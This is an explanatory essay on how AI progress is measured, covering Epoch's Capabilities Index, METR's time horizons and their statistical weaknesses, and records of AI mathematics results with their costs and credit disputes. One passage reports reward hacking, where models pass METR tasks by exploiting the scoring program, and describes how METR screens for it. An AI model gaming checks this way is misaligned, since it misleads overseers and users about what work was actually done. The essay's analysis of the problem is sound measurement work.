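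Newer models' scores moved by similar amounts. ProPakistani, a news site, reported Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160 when Fable 5 took the lead in June. By September each had gained about a point and a half, so the gap between them was almost unchanged. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which argues that the index began rising faster in 2024, listed Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0. By September its score had fallen to 153.1. A change of one or two points between editions is therefore weak evidence about the model itself.

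Some apparent changes come from a difference in what Epoch counts as a model. GPT-5 mini scored 142.0 at medium effort in the earlier edition and 145.9 in September, when Epoch used its best score at any setting.

### Does one number fit?

The Rosetta Stone paper says that no single number can fully describe a model's abilities. Its researchers used one anyway to see whether the simplest version would work. On average, this single number explained 71% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The researchers had fitted their curves to these same scores, so predictions for new tests would probably be less accurate.

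The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, than its general capability predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of benchmark scores that account for the most variation. The first combination gave every benchmark a positive weight and accounted for about half the variation. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored highly on it if they were good at using computers and working through long tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Five Claude models had the highest scores, which is why the paper calls it "Claudiness".

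Epoch's figure of half is much lower than the 90% that Krakauer found with the same technique, but he used five older benchmarks and Epoch used a broader, more recent collection. Epoch's figure is also approximate, because it filled many gaps in the data with estimates from similar models. According to Krakauer, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's mental test scores. Epoch's result therefore suggests that AI benchmarks are about as one-dimensional as human tests, while Krakauer's suggests that they are far more so. Epoch's result is the better guide to the ECI, because the index covers a similar range of tests.

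Krakauer's provisional finding that the common factor weakened once reasoning models arrived would be a more serious problem for the index if it held up. The factor's share of the variation had already dropped to 80% among the seven models he included from April to September 2024. But he had only four later models, and four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if their scores were random.

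Even a perfect fit wouldn't explain why the scores move together. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical pattern from a real underlying ability that causes it. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction between a "deep" world and a "contingent" one, either of which would produce the same rising index. In the deep world, models have one basic ability, and improving it improves everything. In the contingent world, each skill takes separate work, but developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

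The difference matters for forecasts and for tests outside the index. In the deep world, a model with a higher ECI should also be better at a task that no developer has trained for. In the contingent world it might not be, and progress would depend on developers continuing to pay for improvement in every field. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It suggests testing this with a benchmark of something unusual that isn't in the training data. The puzzles from an undisclosed game come fairly close to such a benchmark, and models have improved on them too, which points toward the deep world.

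Epoch has since built separate indexes for software and mathematics. Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude were better at software than expected from their general ECI. Claude's shortfall in mathematics may be narrowing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general ones. Where these narrower scores exist, they are more useful than the general score for choosing a model for one kind of work.

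People fit poorly on the scale. Results on GPQA's science questions would put expert humans below OpenAI's o3, while the first results on ARC-AGI-3's games would put ordinary humans far above o3's successors. The ECI measures difficulty for language models, so a score of 150 or 174 is not a multiple or percentage of human ability.

### Is a point worth the same everywhere?

Epoch AI says that the ECI scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This is true in the limited sense that a ten-point rise multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts. The odds are the model's expected score divided by the share it gets wrong, and they equal e^(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Ten more points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on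 WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope.

But the scores don't force anyone to use that scale. Define a new capability B = e^C and a new difficulty d = e^D. The formula becomes

expected score = B^α / (B^α + d^α)

and gives exactly the same prediction for every model on every benchmark. Capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 turn into 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The two steps were equal on the old scale, and now the second is nearly three times the first. No benchmark result could show which scale is right, because both fit the data equally well. So a straight line on an ECI chart means that the odds of success grow at a steady rate, and doesn't show that "intelligence" increases by equal amounts each year.

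Epoch AI accepts part of this point. It warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the ECI, and gives METR's time horizons as an example. When the index came out, a gain of five ECI points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task a model could manage. The paper's formula gives a similar factor, 2.2. Going from 130 to 150 would therefore multiply task length by 16 to 22, and each five-point gain would add more hours than the one before.

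The relationship held reasonably well for the models in the paper, with the ECI's underlying capability explaining 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. It is less certain to hold at 174, which is well beyond the models the researchers used to estimate it.

Another weakness at the top of the scale is that the newest benchmarks are often so hard that few models have done well on them. The paper's researchers think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests, so a model that suddenly does well on one could get too much credit until more results come in. This should correct itself as other models catch up, but it makes a record score least reliable just after release, when most people quote it.

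### Uneven benchmarks and selective scores

If most of the tests in an index cover mathematics and coding, a model that is good at those will look better overall. For example, a model that performs at 160 in mathematics and 150 in everything else would score about 153 on an index of ten equally informative benchmarks if three covered mathematics, and about 156 if six did. That three-point difference is larger than many gaps between rival models.

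Epoch AI replies that it aims for a diverse set of benchmarks and lets the data determine how hard each one is. These rules are sensible, but the statistics can't correct for a subject that hardly appears in the benchmarks. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very good at its speciality.

The mix of tests also changes over time. GPT-4's score on the combined scale depends heavily on exam questions and short problems, while a 2026 model's score can also reflect freelance projects, office work and operating a desktop computer. Models released in between link the older tests to the newer ones, but the tests still measure different skills. Comparing models released a few months apart is therefore safer than comparing GPT-4 with Fable 5.2.

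Results for smaller models are also patchier because Epoch AI gives priority to testing the leading ones, as a member of its staff explained in a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Estimates for small models can therefore be imprecise. In the September table, a small 2023 model called stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b has an estimate of 54, with an interval from 33 to 72.

Selective reporting can raise a score without anyone publishing a false result. Suppose a model's true level is 150 ECI points, and its results on single tests scatter around that level with a standard deviation of 5. If the developer ran ten tests and published only the best four, the model would appear to be at 154.5. Epoch argues that independent results dilute this bias, and the arithmetic supports that. A simple average of the developer's four scores and two independent ones would be 153, and with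 eight independent ones it would be 151.5.

Training towards the benchmarks is harder to deal with, because independent testers will get the inflated score too. If leaked answers helped every model equally, the fit would give the benchmark a lower difficulty, and the models' estimated capabilities would barely change. If they helped newer models more, which is likely for an old public test, some of the memorisation would appear in the index as progress.

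Epoch AI admits that this could lead it to overestimate some models. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train towards benchmarks more aggressively than others do. In the September table, Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the leading open-weight models, is 3.7 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out a week earlier. If Epoch is right about open-weight developers, the real gap is probably wider.

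## Measuring tasks by the time they take people

METR's 50% time horizon measures a model by how long people need for the tasks it completes half the time. It is easier to interpret than an ECI score, which has no meaning outside the index, because readers already know how long five hours is. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues that AI agents should fail more often on longer tasks because they seem to have less trouble with single steps than with stringing many steps together.

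A horizon measures the time tasks take people, not the time the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR. A long list of short tasks doesn't count as a long task. METR treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because someone could split them among 1,000 copies of a model.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

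METR starts by collecting tasks that a computer can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97, mostly software tasks, took people between a minute and 30 hours. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, for instance, took nine minutes. The other seven were machine learning research tasks, each lasting eight hours.

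Skilled people then attempt the tasks while being timed, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours.

Each model gets several attempts at every task, eight in the 2025 paper and six in later measurements. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a pass mark based on human results. On the eight-hour research tasks, the pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. METR gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another, so that a large group of them doesn't dominate the result.

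METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here σ is the logistic function from the previous section, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%.

With a horizon of five hours and a slope of 0.6, the curve gives these chances:

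| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2.5 hours | 65% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 35% |
| 20 hours | 23% |

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural log of 4 is 1.39. Each halving of the task's length adds 0.6 to the log-odds, so going from a 50% chance to an 80% chance takes 1.39 / 0.6, or about 2.3, halvings. That brings the 50% horizon of five hours down to an 80% horizon of about one hour.

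A slope of 0.6 is realistic. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Some models have flatter curves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for that model, which gives a slope of about 0.4. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliable they are.

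A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still fail some of them every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

Repeated runs of an AI system on the same task add less information than the same number of independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. When a system attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

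### How long a task takes a person

The human times are the weakest part of the data, even though the 2025 paper used more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The people timed had about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, or about 3.5 successes per timed task. METR's researchers estimated the times for another 21 tasks.

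Averaging only the successful attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish, but the average ignores their attempt. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%.

The choice of people matters even more. The people METR timed started each task without background knowledge, so their times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than of someone who knows the project. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of METR's own software fixes and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor five hours might take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour.

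AI agents did about as well on these fixes as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. A horizon is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a model could replace a freelancer on an unfamiliar job, but it overstates how much of an experienced employee's day a model could take over.

### The estimates up to May 2026

The figures for GPT-2 and o3 in this table come from Kwa and colleagues, and the one for Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May. The rest come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Lee read them from METR's chart in April.

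| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
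| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The table mixes results from different editions of METR's tasks, which METR expanded in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1. METR's explanatory notes still give GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, while Lee found three hours on the newer chart. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 previously measured models. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, partly because they would have needed major changes to the testing software. The early part of the trend therefore still depends on the original tasks.

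Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Using only models from 2024, they found a doubling time of 143 days. In the January 2026 edition, METR put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. These last two figures are somewhat too short because they predate the correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

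Small differences in doubling time make large differences in annual growth. If a horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, one that doubles every four months grows eightfold, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold.

A reader can roughly check the recent rate from the table. GPT-4's four minutes and Opus 4.6's 12 hours are 7.5 doublings apart, and the models were released 35 months apart, so each doubling took about 4.7 months. But Lee points out that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from five to 66 hours. The doubling time would be 5.6 months at five hours and 3.5 months at 66. One uncertain estimate at the end of the series can therefore make growth look steady or sharply faster. Lee also quotes David Rein of METR, who said the measurement is "extremely noisy".

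Fitting a line through all the models, as METR does, is much safer than comparing two. Errors in different models' horizons also tend to be correlated. If the sample of tasks happens to be easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the growth between models will be about right. Kwa and colleagues therefore had more confidence in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

### Why the estimates failed at the top

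METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence of where the model's ability ended.

Time Horizon 1.1 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In a simplified case where each took a person 12 hours, the slope was 0.6, and only these tasks counted, a model that solved 20 of them would have a horizon of 24 hours. The horizon would be 15 hours if the model solved 17 and 41 hours if it solved 23, so a difference of six tasks would almost triple the estimate.

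When METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it included a notice that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Many of the human times were also guesses. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR couldn't get valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks, often because too few people had succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead. The share was about 12% in the 2025 paper. The guesses are probably concentrated among the long tasks, because METR can time a task only if someone finishes it.

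Researchers can instead estimate human time from AI results. *BRIDGE* (2026) fits a straight line between the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI and the logarithm of the human time. The line explains 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty goes with about 2.26 times as much human time. *BRIDGE* then uses the line to estimate times for other benchmarks whose tasks had no exact timings. These estimates are useful for planning, but using them to measure AI progress would be circular because they are derived from AI performance.

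Cheating is another source of uncertainty. A model sometimes gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for suspicious runs. Several people then review those runs and decide whether to change the scores.

The decision about how to count cheating can matter more than random error. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, with 45 honest successes, 25 successes by cheating and 30 failures. Its success rate is 45% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 60% if they are left out and 70% if they count as successes. With a slope of 0.6 and no other tasks, the horizon would be about 6, 13 or 21 hours, respectively. With a slope of 0.4, it would range from about 6 to 35 hours.

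None of these rules is right for every purpose. The lowest figure counts cheating as failure, which suits a customer who wants the work done. But it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks if it had been unable to cheat. The highest figure counts cheating as success, which is hard to defend as a measure of software skill. As models cheat more often, a published horizon becomes hard to interpret without its scoring rule.

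### The November 2026 update

METR published an updated version of its chart on 20 November 2026, with a new task set, TH2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It also says that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. That is close to the rate for models since 2023, but the 2025 paper's headline figure was seven months.

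METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old set. This addresses the shortage of hard tasks, which was the main reason the old estimates failed. Human times remain uncertain, since very long tasks are the most expensive to time. A TH2 horizon isn't directly comparable with one from an earlier edition, even for the same model.

METR also added tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

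These results deserve attention because developers can't easily train for work that a computer can't check. For example, it might take months to see whether a research direction was a good choice, and people may disagree about the answer. But evaluation design and philosophy are only two kinds of judgement, and METR's staff are demanding judges of evaluations, so the results don't show how far models lag in other open-ended work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised claims about rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tasks and said much more work was needed.

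Models have also struggled with tasks where each improvement is expensive. METR measures this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

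METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours to make the training 1% faster, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The project's maintainer thought the project could use about 70% of the models' ideas, but that many weren't very original.

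This is a single, heavily optimised project, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. Still, the result fits a pattern METR had already seen, in which AI agents are quicker than people at cheap tasks but fall behind as tasks get harder and budgets grow. A time horizon can't show this pattern because it doesn't account for the cost of running the model.

### Which objections affect the level, and which the trend

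Some errors make every horizon too long or too short by the same factor, without changing the doubling time. An error affects the trend only if that factor varies with task length or from one generation of models to the next.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. One of his reasons is that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer scores all of them, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. He takes this list from METR's own paper.

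The evidence supports Witkin on the level of performance. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task was novel or took place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But performance improved at a similar rate on both, which is evidence against Witkin's objection as a criticism of the trend. It isn't conclusive, because even the messiest tasks were tidy compared with most jobs. Companies' own research tasks are a harder test. OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), and Naam sees a widening gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

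Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. The sample is small, with three or four successful attempts per task, but ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that the bias matters more. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, because random errors on different tasks partly cancel out. The errors wouldn't cancel if all the people were unusually fast or slow. A shared error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

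The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If horizons double every four months, estimating their length wrongly by a factor of 2.3 puts models about five months too early or too late. On the 2025 paper's figures, measuring against project maintainers instead of contractors would put models nine to 17 months further back. That difference matters a lot to an employer deciding what to automate today, but much less to a five-year forecast.

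Critics also object to the 50% threshold, since few people would give work to an employee who failed half the time. This objection, too, mostly concerns the level of the horizon rather than its growth rate. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days. But the two don't always rise together. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, while its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

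For work where errors have serious consequences, even an 80% success rate is too low. On the curve with a five-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the 90% horizon is 24 minutes and the 99% horizon is about a minute and a half. The 99% figure isn't reliable enough to use. METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon properly, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

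Nguyen and Fithian make a subtler criticism. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced that straight line with a flexible curve, f:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI system's ability. Their curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is only a little harder for AI than a two-minute one. Outside that range the curve is close to a straight line. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

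To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, they split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the model on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. Both versions of their model did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and the methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems.

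They don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted ability without converting it to human time, it matched METR's horizons almost exactly after rescaling (an R² of 0.996). METR's line therefore seems to be a good record of growing software ability, but the human times it gives are only approximate, and they are least dependable between two and 30 minutes.

The same problem could return at the top of the new chart. Doubling a task's length from 100 to 200 hours may not raise its difficulty by the same amount as doubling it from five to ten. If difficulty levels off again, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little improvement in the models. If difficulty rises steeply instead, horizons could barely move despite real progress. METR would have to check the relationship between length and difficulty again on the long tasks in TH2, which is hard because many of the human times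 are estimates.

METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could change the trend. If the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the eight-minute ones, the long tasks would take a typical person 120 times as long as the short ones, instead of 60. A doubling time measured as seven months would then actually be about six, so AI would have advanced faster than the chart shows. Outsiders can't yet test for this bias, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed.

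SWE-bench Verified may already have such a bias. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, roughly twice as fast as on METR's tasks. Its human times are estimates of how long engineers who already know the code would take. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates understate how long outsiders would need, especially on the easier tasks, which would make the horizon appear to rise faster than it does.

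### Other kinds of work

METR's headline time horizon is based on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a follow-up comparison, METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves differed widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a five-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of minutes in one field and days in another.

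Results also depend on the scoring method. METR found that AI agents scored substantially lower when reviewers judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems. It compares METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves rank the models similarly and give horizons of the same order of magnitude. But the results depend on which people set the baseline, which problems are included and how many attempts each model made, so the researchers treat a horizon as a summary of one benchmark rather than a fixed property of the model.

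In some fields the method hardly works, because the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR ran into this problem with questions about videos. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time predicted AI success only weakly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such work, a model might fail many tasks that take people ten minutes and succeed at many that take them a day, so a single time horizon would be of very little use to an employer deciding which tasks to hand over.

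## Recording accomplishments outside benchmarks

METR can time a task only if someone has finished it, and a benchmark contains only tasks that someone thought of in advance. AI systems now do things that neither method covers. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. On 19 July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the three-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about which polynomial functions can be reversed, and said that Claude Fable 5 had discovered it.

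Lists of such accomplishments have also grown because benchmarks became too easy. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI expanded its work on unsolved problems after its models saturated its existing maths benchmarks. Judging what the strongest systems can do therefore requires records of individual accomplishments as well as benchmark scores, and the quality of those records varies widely.

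### Lists with rules and lists without

The most closely watched list covers Erdős problems. Bloom began collecting them in early 2023 for his own use, and the list now has 1,217. The mathematician Terence Tao started a separate page that tracks what AI has contributed to them. Citing that page, Scientific American reports that AI tools helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column after October 2025. It also reports that most of this help was a kind of literature search, so the figure is not a count of new proofs.

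Epoch AI's list of open problems has stricter entry rules. *FrontierMath*, which announced the pilot version, explains that news of solved Erdős problems was hard to interpret because readers couldn't tell whether a problem mattered or how hard people had tried to solve it. Epoch therefore takes problems that professional mathematicians have attempted without success and sorts them by significance with the help of an editorial board. A solution to one of these problems is clearly meaningful, but a failure is harder to interpret because Epoch estimates that 10–40% of the 50 problems have no solution of the kind it asks for.

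Epoch AI also estimates how many mathematics preprints acknowledge help from AI, and what sort of help, by having AI models analyse the full text of papers that mention it. This count includes everyday assistance that never makes the news, and a reader can compare it with the total number of preprints. But it depends on what authors disclose, so it would rise if journals started to demand disclosure, even if AI use did not. In biology, Epoch AI found that researchers now acknowledge language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They use the language models for tasks such as reading, writing and coding, so the finding is good evidence of wide use but not of discoveries.

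Bloggers and newsletter writers also keep running lists, usually without rules. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026), a blogger who logs AI news, recorded that the company had spent less than $2,000 on each. But *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes OpenAI as saying it spent roughly $2,000 on all ten together. Anyone who copied the first figure would overstate the cost tenfold. Still, Willison made an important point on the day of the announcement, which was that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them.

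### What a usable entry contains

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said that most evidence of this kind had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". He named four weaknesses: companies announce successes but not failures, they often don't disclose costs, outsiders can't tell how much people helped, and part of the solution may already have been published. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody tries different models on the same problems. An entry with the following fields would let a reader check for most of these weaknesses.

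| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| System | Model, version and harness, and whether outsiders can use the model |
| Date | When the system produced the result, and when its developer announced it |
| Human share | Who chose the problem, wrote the prompts, supplied ideas and edited the result |
| Cost | Spending on the successful attempt and on all attempts |
| Checking | Who checked the result, how, and whether they work for the developer |
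| Earlier work | Whether anyone had already found the solution or its main idea |
| Failures | How many problems the system tried, and how many attempts it made |

A developer can announce a result weeks before publishing it. In September 2026 OpenAI said that a model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the company didn't say which ones, so nobody could have made a usable entry from the announcement. A list that dates the results to October, when the proofs appeared, would put them a little late.

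The field for earlier work needs more than a yes or no. One of the ten August results improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the proof depends on an argument that OpenAI's paper presented as its own but that came from a 2016 paper by the mathematician Stephen Miller and a collaborator. Another result showed that at least one group, a basic structure in algebra, lacks a property called soficity. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had said that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, but later changed the wording.

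Miller accuses OpenAI of effectively plagiarising his research, while the company says it meets the standards expected of human mathematicians. Whoever is right, the results are evidence that the model could combine published ideas to reach something new, but much weaker evidence that it could invent those ideas. An entry could record whether the full solution was already in print, only the main idea was, or a search had found no close precedent.

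A list would be more useful if it also included estimates of how long the work would have taken people, like those METR makes for its tasks. But for a problem nobody had solved, any such figure is a guess, and the list should label it as one.

### One model, several success rates

FrontierMath Erdős is unusual because a reader can see the failures along with the successes. In the benchmark run, with its limit of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra had one attempt at each conjecture. Epoch then made more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and reported them separately. The results support several quite different headlines:

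| What is counted | Solved | Total cost | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run | 2 of 68 (2.9%) | About $20,000 | About $10,000 |
| All of Epoch's attempts with Astra | 5 of 68 (7.4%) | Over $220,000 | Over $44,000 |
| Only the cheapest success on each solved problem | 5 | $1,586 | $317 |
| Solutions by anyone up to 29 October 2026 | 17 of 68 (25%) | Unknown | Unknown |

Using the third row, a company that announced only its successes could truthfully say that its model had settled five important open problems for $317 each, although getting those five solutions cost almost 140 times as much in total. OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for ten results covers the tokens "needed to find solutions", which may or may not include failed attempts. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls the ten "a selection", so there were presumably other results.

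Astra's 2.9% success rate applies to a single attempt at $300. The 7.4% figure combines attempts with different budgets, and Astra had more tries at some conjectures than at others. Neither figure is its true success rate. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, but problem 1 in two of four, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three each. At those rates, Astra would solve about three of the 68 conjectures, or a little under 5%, with one attempt at each and a larger budget. This estimate is rough because the attempts varied and there were few of them.

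The extra spending brought steeply diminishing returns. Going from two solutions to five cost about $200,000 more, or roughly $67,000 for each new one. Most of that money must have gone to failed attempts, because Epoch completed 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures and solved none of them. So a customer couldn't simply order another solution for $44,000.

A benchmark's rules can exclude a notable result, as they did with Problem 1. The problem dates from 1931 and concerns how large the biggest number in a set must be if every subset has a different sum. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture about it during the benchmark run. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch had used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. At Astra's actual prices the disproof cost $405, which was over the $300 limit, so Epoch didn't count it. With it, the score would have been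 4.4%. Epoch was right to leave it out, since every other model had to stay within the limit, but the score therefore omits what may be the most striking result of the exercise.

The 17 solutions in the last row include work by anyone, with or without AI. Epoch AI lists them by origin: official benchmark runs, its other attempts, and outside solutions. Many of the outside solutions came from one OpenAI release in October.

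### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on open mathematical problems, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal model, which outsiders can't test. The release is much better documented than most announcements and fills in several of the fields.

The company puts the average computing used at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The exceptions include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and people edited that paper to make it easier to read. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families but not the prompts, so outsiders can't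 check how much guidance the prompts contained. Several mathematicians suspect that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, came up with some of the more specialised questions.

Unusually, OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had posed to the model, roughly 4,000. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but this isn't a success rate. The model may have solved more problems, because OpenAI published only results that it judged significant, or fewer, because some of the published proofs may be wrong. Without the full list of problems, nobody can say how hard they were or compare the 9.3% with Astra's 2.9% on Bloom's selection.

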